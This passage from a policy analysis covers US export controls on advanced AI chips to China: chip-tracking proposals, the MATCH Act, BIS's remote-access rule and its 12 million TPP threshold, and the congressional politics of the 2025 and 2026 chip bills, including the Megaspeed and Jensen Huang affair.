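Smuggling often starts with a legal sale. For example, a company in Southeast Asia orders servers for its data center and then resells them to a buyer in China. BIS can see the paperwork for the original sale but may learn of the resale only from an inspection or a tip.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored the House version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

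Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate chips because the signals rarely reach the inside of a data center and are easy to fake. A common alternative relies on the speed of light. Each chip holds a secret key that is very hard to extract. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip returns it signed with the key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A server in Singapore that gets such a reply can rule out mainland China, which is much farther away.

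A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 40 milliseconds to reply because the network is busy, and a chip in Shenzhen could take just as long. An unplugged chip gives no reading. Location checks are therefore most useful for clearing honest buyers, which leaves inspectors with fewer places to visit. Inventory monitoring could work in a similar way. A data center would regularly report its chips' serial numbers, and a missing number would prompt questions.

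Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software can track the location of their processors for US government audits. Three days later, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee.

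The announcement makes it hard for Nvidia to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that tracking would stop a determined smuggler. Software running on a customer's own servers may be easier to disable than a check built into the chip. A trial in which testers tried to move chips without being caught would provide better evidence. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so a smuggler could buy through another kind of company. And Nvidia can drop its policy at any time.

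Tracking could also reduce Nvidia's sales in China, where the internet regulator objected in 2025 to proposals for chips that report their location. And a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A company in Beijing could rent a server in Malaysia that passes every check.

### Chipmaking tools and the MATCH Act

The Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips rely on foreign machines. The Dutch company ASML makes scanners, which print tiny circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes tools for other steps. The Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls. Where those are looser than the American ones, Chinese factories can buy machines from ASML or Tokyo Electron that American companies are barred from selling them.

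The MATCH Act, which Pete Ricketts sponsored, would address this gap in two stages. American officials would first negotiate for a period with key allies to bring their limits into line with American ones. The administration would then have to apply American controls to the foreign companies directly.

The second stage would rely on the authority the U.S. government already claims over foreign-made goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. ASML could then need a U.S. license to ship a scanner assembled in the Netherlands to Shanghai. If it shipped without one, BIS could penalize the company or restrict its American suppliers.

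Much of the bill's pressure on allies would come from this threat. The Dutch government could keep administering the rules for ASML only if it agreed to tighter limits. Otherwise, BIS would take over and administer American rules. The AI Action Plan had also recommended using American jurisdiction against allies that did not cooperate, but it let officials decide whether and when to do so. Under the MATCH Act, a president who let the talks continue indefinitely would be defying the law.

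ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. That is roughly the most it could lose in a year like this one. The loss would be smaller if the limits spared machines for older kinds of chips, or if buyers elsewhere bought the machines that China could not buy.

The scanners that Chinese factories already own may matter more in the short run than new ones. A ban on new scanners limits how fast China can add factories, but existing scanners can keep working for years if they get spare parts and regular adjustment by trained engineers. Without that servicing, a factory produces fewer usable chips. Earlier provisions would have barred companies such as ASML from sending employees to service existing scanners. The softened text allows this with American permission, which Eastland calls a small win for the toolmakers.

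The effect of the license requirement depends on the standard that officials apply. Under a presumption of denial, it would be almost as strict as the ban. Under case-by-case review, ASML might keep most of its service business. Unless the final text sets a standard, the choice will belong to BIS, and so to the president.

David Sacks's reason for selling chips to China is a weak one for selling it chipmaking tools. He wanted Nvidia to take customers from Huawei, but an ASML scanner in a Chinese factory helps Huawei make more chips to sell. One worry, as with chips, is that a cutoff would push Chinese companies to build their own scanners. How soon they could do so is the main uncertainty in the case for the bill.

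### How renting became a route around the controls

The worldwide license requirement of October 2023 covers chips that are "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The rule did not expressly state whether this included chips that a Chinese company only rented time on. BIS had also advised that its regulations did not cover a company providing computing capacity, because the company shipped nothing to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and companies built data centers there that rented computing power to Chinese customers.

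*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Those H100s would have a combined TPP of about 19 billion, more than ten times that of all the H200s Nvidia can have sold to China under license by October. The article's estimates could be well off, because they come from a model, and an earlier version in April put remote access at more than a third of all China's computing power.

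ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could have used these chips only by renting or smuggling them.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand ECRA so that BIS could restrict foreign adversaries' use of American chips rented through cloud services. BIS had argued for the bill. The Senate has not passed it, and it is not among the three bills cleared for the defense bill, so it will lapse when the new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027. BIS has already acted under its existing powers.

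### The 12 million TPP threshold

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) disclosed in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The text uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order.

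The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if the exporter knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies from a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and about two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200 chips, at about 15,800 TPP each, which is close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA cites. For Blackwell B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, the limit is about 333 chips, or about 42 eight-chip servers.

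This is a low limit for AI work. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice this much computing power without a license as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies each reportedly received about 10,000 H200s in 2026, roughly 13 times the threshold.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting chips among them. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H200s in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator's suppliers need a license.

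A Chinese company might get around the rule by renting 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centers, 7,000 in all, without any site passing 12 million TPP. It could not easily train one large model on chips scattered like this, but it could run finished models for users, since each request needs only a few chips. If BIS enforces it well, the rule should therefore hold back China's training more than its inference.

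The law firms differ somewhat on how to count several Chinese customers at one site. WilmerHale says BIS counts the combined access of all companies from restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold in terms of a single company and advises operators to track computing power by customer group. If two unrelated Chinese startups each rented 400 H200s, their combined total of about 12.7 million TPP would exceed the limit, but neither would exceed it alone.

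### Who counts as a Chinese customer

As in the 2023 rule, a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, so ByteDance cannot avoid the limit by renting through a unit in Singapore. The words "for an entity" extend the rule to intermediaries, so an exporter needs a license if it has reason to know that a data center is serving a non-Chinese customer that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that exporters must therefore check customers more closely, because they have to learn what their customers' customers do.

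Exporters must obtain information about the data center's own checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use. Exporters therefore have a reason to ask questions, since they can no longer plead ignorance if they don't.

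The rule also applies after delivery. If a data center in Thailand bought its chips for local banks and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license, even though the chips had not moved. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in the original purchase.

BIS will review applications case by case and expects about 100 more a year. It did not list the factors it will consider. Case-by-case review makes renting chips easier to get approved than owning them. A Chinese company that wants its own H200s in a Malaysian data center faces a presumption of denial, while an operator that wants to rent it the same chips gets a decision on the merits.

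ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because BIS attached the requirement to exports and a delivery to Virginia is not an export. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips there. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. If it does not, American cloud companies could serve Chinese customers from U.S. data centers on a scale that would need a license abroad.

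### Five countries with extra checks

BIS added a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach prohibited users. Exporters now need a license to ship such chips to about 45 countries, including these five, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

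BIS will decide these applications case by case, weighing each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and other penalties under the rule. Terms are easier for the United Arab Emirates, where applications for most shipments get a presumption of approval and certain preapproved buyers need no license.

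Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license to receive chips in the five countries, provided the exporter sends BIS a monthly report naming the parties and their parents, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the destination. But this exemption does not cover the limit on renting. Microsoft could receive 10,000 chips in Malaysia without a license, but its supplier would need one if the supplier knew that Microsoft would rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company.

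### The 90 days and the exemptions

Data centers that were already renting out more than the threshold to Chinese companies must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, or "face future export restrictions". An application can take 90 days or more to settle, so an operator that applied in mid-December could follow the rules and still be without a license in February. BIS has not explained what would happen to such an operator.

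Some operators also risk revealing what BIS considers past violations when they apply. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already covered any data center where a Chinese company rented more than half of the computing power, and it wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. By this reading, an operator that had rented 6,000 of its 10,000 chips to a Chinese company since 2024 had been receiving chips in breach of the rules all along. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The old advice that computing services fell outside the regulations is good evidence for the companies, though it concerned cloud services in general, not chips exported mainly for a Chinese renter.

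Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect could go ahead under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. The more important exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must do nothing else, and one that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS.

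Large Chinese internet companies run some of the world's biggest recommender systems, so the exemption could be worth a great deal to them. It will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next, and the data center may not know which they are being used for. Katten also found an inconsistency in the rule, which exempts recommender systems but says in its introduction that existing operators serving them have only 90 days before they need a license.

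### Foreign factories and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also made it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made at foreign factories. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed two ways to rebut this presumption when the designer or its parent is in China, in another country where chips need a license, or in one of the five added countries. These designers now generally need approved or authorized status. The change also affects friendly countries such as Israel. Chip designers headquartered there cannot qualify as authorized, according to Holland & Knight, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

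The same document formally repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its control on model weights, and the special licensing arrangements that went with them. BIS kept its claim to worldwide authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and it kept a license exception for companies that make chips and servers.

Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the new rule sets no national caps on computing power, so a data center in most friendly countries can buy any number of Nvidia chips if it has no large Chinese customers. That should please governments that resented the Diffusion Rule's tiers. But the new rule is harder for BIS to enforce, because officials can count the chips entering a country more easily than they can trace who is renting them.

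### A rule, a clause and a stalled bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act now has its own clauses on remote access, meant to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centers. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed them. Brian Mast disclosed in November that the White House had added provisions on the subject, so the administration has asked Congress to legislate on something its own rule already covers.

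| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it does about renting | What a later president could change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule | In force since November 19 | Requires a license above 12 million TPP | Everything |
| AI OVERWATCH clauses | Cleared for the defense bill, not yet law | Aim to block Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad | Whatever the final text leaves to officials |
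| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not law | Gives BIS clear power to control remote access | Any control that BIS adopted under it |

One reason to want a statute is that BIS may lack the power it has claimed. WilmerHale notes that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new authority, and then issued the rule without it. BIS's best defense is that it still regulates chips and not services, because the license applies to sending or transferring the hardware, and its regulations already treated a change in how someone uses a product as a kind of transfer. That defense is weaker for a data center that bought its chips years ago and has only signed a new customer. But a company challenging the rule would also face an obstacle, because courts rarely review decisions under ECRA. It would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority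 under the act.

A later president could undo the rule without going to court. BIS could raise the threshold tenfold, to about 7,600 H200s, effective the same day. It could also take Malaysia off the list or widen the recommender exemption. Or it could leave the text alone and approve every application, since it has given no criteria for refusing one. The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule by announcement, 18 months before the formal repeal. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the new rule either.

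Only Congress could repeal a limit set by statute, but the executive branch would still decide whatever the statute left open. Under the Chip Security Act, a president could not excuse exporters from tracking, but the Commerce Department might choose a weak method. Under the MATCH Act, he could not abandon the controls on chipmaking tools, but BIS might approve every license request to service those tools. The Remote Access Security Act would protect least, because it would allow BIS to control remote access to chips without requiring it to do so.

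The Senate defense bill would ban Blackwell sales for 18 months, while the BIS rule has no end date. If the final text puts the same time limit on the remote-access clauses, they could lapse in mid-2028, leaving the BIS rule as the only control on renting computing power.

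## Why the chip bills failed in 2025 and advanced in 2026

In December 2025 congressional leaders dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill, although the Senate had passed it. A year later they cleared three chip bills for the next defense bill. In both years, the outcome depended on the last stage of the legislative process, when a few people settle the text in private.

### How a provision gets into the defense bill

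The House and Senate armed services committees each write their own version of the NDAA. A legislator can get a chip provision into a committee's draft, offer it as an amendment when the committee votes, or try again on the floor. If a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, the House committee usually requires its sponsor to bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to consider it first. The rule also covers the committee's own draft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). For export controls, the letter would come from the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee.

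On the House floor, a special rule determines which amendments members may offer. Senators usually agree among themselves on which amendments to consider, and the leaders of the Armed Services Committee often bundle many of them into one "manager's" package. In 2024 the Senate's package contained 93 amendments. A provision in such a package can advance without its own vote.

The two chambers then have to pass identical text, which a conference committee of members from both chambers traditionally writes. For fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025, the four leaders of the armed services committees negotiated the text themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025). People in Congress call them the "Big Four", and in 2025 they were Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith and Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2025).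 Each chamber votes on their agreement as a whole, so a member who wants a dropped provision back has little choice but to oppose the entire defense bill.

The Big Four also need the consent of party leaders and of the chairs whose committees cover a subject. In 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson opposed wider fertility coverage for service members, and it was dropped from the bill. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, wanted to include a housing package, but his House counterpart, French Hill, objected, and it was dropped even though Democrats on both committees supported it, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025).

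The White House has no vote in these talks, but its officials can lobby everyone who does. Trump can also veto the defense bill, though the threat is weak. Presidents have vetoed the bill for six fiscal years since 1977, and Congress still enacted one each time. Trump issued the most recent veto in December 2020.

### The defeat of GAIN AI

The House passed its defense authorization bill (NDAA) on September 10, 2025, by 231 votes to 196. It contained neither GAIN AI nor the Chip Security Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). In the Senate, Wicker put GAIN AI in his manager's amendment, but by late September David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove it. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared the bill would undercut its plan to spread American chips around the world and conflict with its recent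 deals on sales to China.

Sacks lost in the Senate, which passed its defense bill with GAIN AI included. The October vote was 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Banks has since said, correctly, that GAIN AI "passed the Senate", but senators were voting on the whole defense bill, so the tally is weak evidence of how many of them wanted chip limits.

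Because the House bill had no similar provision, opponents only had to persuade House leaders to refuse the Senate's text. The Big Four first met to settle differences on November 18, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025). A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined Sacks's campaign and that officials were calling key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Axios put the bill's chances at "slim to none".

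Banks had tried to make the bill hard for this White House to oppose. It promised American buyers "first dibs", which was an "America first" argument, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) pointed out. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, also backed the bill, which would have put their orders ahead of Chinese ones and exempted "trusted" companies from some license requirements. Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers.

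On December 3, 2025, Jensen Huang came to Washington, where he met Trump and spoke to reporters outside Johnson's office. GAIN AI was dropped within days, according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Negotiators released the final text on December 7, and on December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The timing suggests that the White House had a motive to oppose GAIN AI, since it could have held up the sales Trump was about to allow.

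Nvidia's role in the defeat of GAIN AI is hard to measure. Banks told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Warren also blamed Huang's lobbying for its defeat. But the White House had its own reasons to oppose the bill and made its own calls, so the bill might have failed even without Nvidia's spending.

The White House also wanted the same defense bill to include a moratorium on state AI laws, but House Republican leaders scrapped the moratorium because members of both chambers strongly opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *IVF, China, and housing*. The White House needed only a few powerful objections to remove GAIN AI, but it needed broad agreement to add the moratorium.

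Congress also restricted business with China that year by limiting American investment there in the final defense bill, although Microsoft and other technology companies had raised technical concerns. Republican leaders had cut the investment limits from a 2024 spending bill after Elon Musk attacked the bill. The investment limits succeeded on the next attempt, so GAIN AI's defeat did not mean that chip limits had no future.

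The Senate sent the final bill to Trump on December 17 by 77 votes to 20, The Washington Times (2025) reported, the same tally as in October. Removing GAIN AI had not reduced the bill's total support.

### From Mast's committee to the Senate's defense bill

Mast introduced AI OVERWATCH while the administration was preparing to license the H200, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Two Republicans, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, voted no without explanation. Barr had sponsored the House bill to limit investment in China.

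The lopsided vote depended on a compromise over the H200. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced a bill to ban its sale. He accepted Mast's version because it would stop Blackwell sales and put the H200 through review. Republicans voted down a Democratic amendment declaring that selling the H200 to China endangered national security. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present. He warned that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review moved to the start of the license process so it would not delay production.

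The administration was already divided over the bill. Sacks had endorsed an online post attributing the bill to "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff, while Mast said he had based part of his revised text on "technical assistance" from the administration, according to Roll Call. Agencies often help fix the wording of bills they dislike, so the help was not an endorsement. No similar help appears in the reporting on GAIN AI.

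Mast's sponsorship also strengthened the bill's position in the House. GAIN AI's leading supporter was a senator, and its opponents lobbied House leaders, whereas Mast, who wrote AI OVERWATCH, chaired the House committee responsible for export controls. That committee's objection could otherwise have kept the provision out. In April Warren, the senior Democrat on the corresponding Senate committee, joined Banks in backing the Senate version.

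None of this got chip limits into the House's defense bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill 44 to 12 in early June, after 14 hours and about 900 amendments, according to *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (Donnelly, 2026). The full House later passed the bill without Mast's chip amendment.

The Senate's version again carried the chip limits, and by mid-July it included AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with a Senate text that had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. GAIN AI had passed the full Senate by that point in 2025, so the 2026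 bills were procedurally further behind.

The 2026 bills asked less of Trump. In 2025 Banks tried to restrict sales that Trump wanted. AI OVERWATCH matched Trump's existing refusal to sell Blackwell chips and left the H200 decision to him, so the White House could accept it without reversing a deal.

Nvidia and AMD still opposed it, and they used the approach that had worked in 2025. In September they were lobbying the administration to strip or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), a report on a small AI news site. This is more credible because The Information later reported, as relayed by The Korea Times, that Nvidia had lobbied against limits on Chinese access to foreign data centers.

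### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. GAIN AI failed in 2025 even though lawmakers could point to this large suspected smuggling case throughout the year.

On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that U.S. intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded and said they were meant to smear Beijing. Reuters has been unable to reach Alice Huang.

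Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on November 8 and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Huang told Congress in writing that he had never believed she was a spy. He also said Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

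The affair damaged Jensen Huang, the chip bills' most effective opponent. In November 2025, while Congress was deciding on GAIN AI, he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. A year later he accepted under oath that smugglers were getting them into China. Warren accused him of lying, and he replied, "I made statements that were truthful", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

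At the same hearing, Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies first. Banks asked why Nvidia had fought GAIN AI, a bill that would require this, and reminded Huang that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he did not recall the remark and did not know the bill's details, according to Eastland.

The investigation also weakened the case for leaving enforcement to the Commerce Department. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026 an Nvidia spokesman said the company had cut off new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that Commerce had still not blacklisted Megaspeed. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity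 List on November 23.

Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list in June. But Teter appeared to tell House investigators that Nvidia decided to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of his closed testimony. He said he might not have told Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia about the decision, so some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed.

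The H200 licenses gave supporters of AI OVERWATCH a more direct argument. On November 19, Mast released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May. Mast published the buyers' names six months after the period the records cover ended, but his bill would give Congress the names 30 days before a license is issued.

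According to the committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Commerce showed Nvidia the proposed H200 license conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance for comment. Teter then relayed the edits to U.S. officials at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Companies routinely comment on rules, but these conditions were meant to restrict the buyers who were commenting. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that neither the companies nor Commerce immediately responded to questions, and that it is unclear whether BIS adopted any of the changes.

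### What the midterms changed

On November 3, five days after the first report about Alice Huang, Democrats won control of both chambers. They had campaigned partly against the AI industry and its data centers. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote.

The result gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the issue before the new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027. If they dropped the chip bills, Democrats could write stricter ones, perhaps including the H200 ban that Republicans had rejected in committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, promised on November 9 to work hard to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill.

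Johnson, whose office Huang had visited during the GAIN AI fight, now saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times. Their shift mattered more than further statements from Banks, Mast, Moolenaar or Ricketts because Johnson and Thune could keep provisions out of the final text. The other four had broken with Trump over chips long before the scandal.

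The industry had more reason to fight the 2026 bills than it had to fight GAIN AI. Trade groups argued that chip tracking would discourage exports and give market share to Chinese companies. AMD, Microsoft and OpenAI could also lose from the restrictions, according to *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Microsoft had supported GAIN AI, so industry support for chip limits was probably weaker in 2026, the year they advanced.

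### Bessent, Lutnick and the White House

Trump's officials disagreed about chips in 2025 too. Several cabinet members opposed selling Blackwell to China. When Huang asked Trump to discuss chip sales with Xi that autumn, the request set off infighting and the administration rejected it. But the White House lobbied Congress against GAIN AI.

By November 2026 the dispute was about enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly led the criticism of Lutnick's record, although the White House publicly backed Lutnick. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether his family's Nvidia holdings had influenced his decisions, which has not been established. The Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman.

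Lawmakers were investigating how Lutnick's Commerce Department had used its discretion, which probably helped the bills. Commerce would normally lead the argument that a new export law was unworkable, but it was hard for the department to ask Congress for more discretion during the investigation. Treasury and the National Security Council had also directed Commerce to issue the November rule on rented computing power, so officials close to Trump were already tightening controls.

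The White House added its remote-access provisions to AI OVERWATCH, and officials gave technical feedback on the MATCH Act. Mast disclosed the additions on November 9, six days after the election, but the White House may have drafted them earlier. Trump had not endorsed any of the bills. He had defended Huang throughout but had also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips.

### Which differences mattered

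| Factor | 2025 | 2026, before November | 2026, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Banks led GAIN AI | The House committee chair and senior Democrats joined | Johnson, Thune and Jeffries favored or expected limits |
| Place in the defense bills | Full Senate's bill, not the House's | Senate committee's bill, not the House's | Leaders cleared all three bills for the final text |
| Nvidia's lobbying | Strong, alongside the White House | Continued, by press accounts | Huang under investigation by Congress |
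| White House position | Lobbied against GAIN AI | Sacks opposed AI OVERWATCH; other officials gave technical help | Added its own provisions but gave no endorsement |
| Megaspeed | Under investigation since 2024 | Still under investigation | Link to Huang public; Commerce blacklisted the company |
| Cabinet | Divided over Blackwell | Divided over the House bill | Reported split over Lutnick's enforcement |
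| Next Congress | More than a year away | Control undecided | Democrats due to take over both chambers |

The changes before November explain how the bills reached the final negotiations, but GAIN AI had got that far too. After November, the people who could remove the bills changed their position. The House had passed its 2026 bill without chip limits even though Mast's committee had backed them 42 to 2, which suggests that House leaders were not yet committed to the limits.

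The bills might have survived anyway. The investment limits, another China measure, had failed one year and passed the next, and the administration had been helping with AI OVERWATCH since January. Evidence that the Big Four had agreed in October to keep the provisions would support this view, but none has appeared.

The election and the scandal are harder to separate because they overlapped. Together they weakened opposition to the bills and gave Republicans a deadline. After an election defeat alone, Nvidia would still have had its main lobbyist, and Trump would still have listened to him. If there had been only the scandal, Republican leaders could have promised hearings and put off the bills until the following year.

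### The final negotiations

Even after the scandal, the chip bills depended on a defense package that had stalled. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations urged Congress to vote on each bill separately, because negotiators often swap provisions in and out of the defense package. Separate votes would have put every member on record, but each bill would probably have needed 60 votes and its own floor time in the Senate, and only weeks were left in the session.

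Supporters got less than they proposed. The package that leaders cleared contained three bills, with a ban on the most advanced chips lasting at least 18 months. A November draft would have made that ban permanent, and the texts in circulation included provisions from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act.

Tim Scott approved that package on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it, and the negotiators needed only his approval. Scott's committee had the same authority over export controls in 2025, so a Senate provision on chips could not easily survive without his support.

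Hours before the news, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. Scott's approval makes that estimate look low. Steinhauser expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it, because Trump wanted more defense spending and money for the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

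As of December 4, 2026, negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Leaders could still pull a provision, as they did with the investment limits in 2024 after Musk's attack. But the bills were already past the stage where the White House usually asks for its last changes and where GAIN AI had failed.

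## What limits set by Congress do to bargaining with Beijing

If Congress passes the defense bill and Trump signs it, some chip limits will be law when he holds talks with Xi in 2027. Opponents argue that a president who cannot relax a control has less to offer Beijing. Supporters can reply that he bargains better when Beijing can see that Congress has taken that power away from him. Skeptics of both arguments doubt that the law would change much, because the president controls enforcement.

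Trump has not yet bargained with Beijing under a chip law, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the deals he has made without one, Beijing's reactions while Congress was considering chip bills, and a 2024 law on TikTok, which Trump declined to enforce while he negotiated the app's sale.

### Fewer concessions to offer

The affiliates rule is the best example of a control that won concessions from China. Trump suspended it after the Busan meeting, and China suspended its newest controls on rare earths. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in a conservative newsletter, adds that Beijing restored trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which make older chips that carmakers need. If Congress had written the affiliates rule into law, Trump could not have suspended it without another vote in Congress.

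The three chip bills would leave the affiliates rule to BIS, however. AI OVERWATCH would stop Trump from offering Blackwell, but he said he had not discussed that chip with Xi in Busan. He could still license the H200, though Beijing has given nothing visible in return for it. Beijing has also limited Chinese companies' purchases of the H200, so it would probably not concede much for permission to buy American chips.

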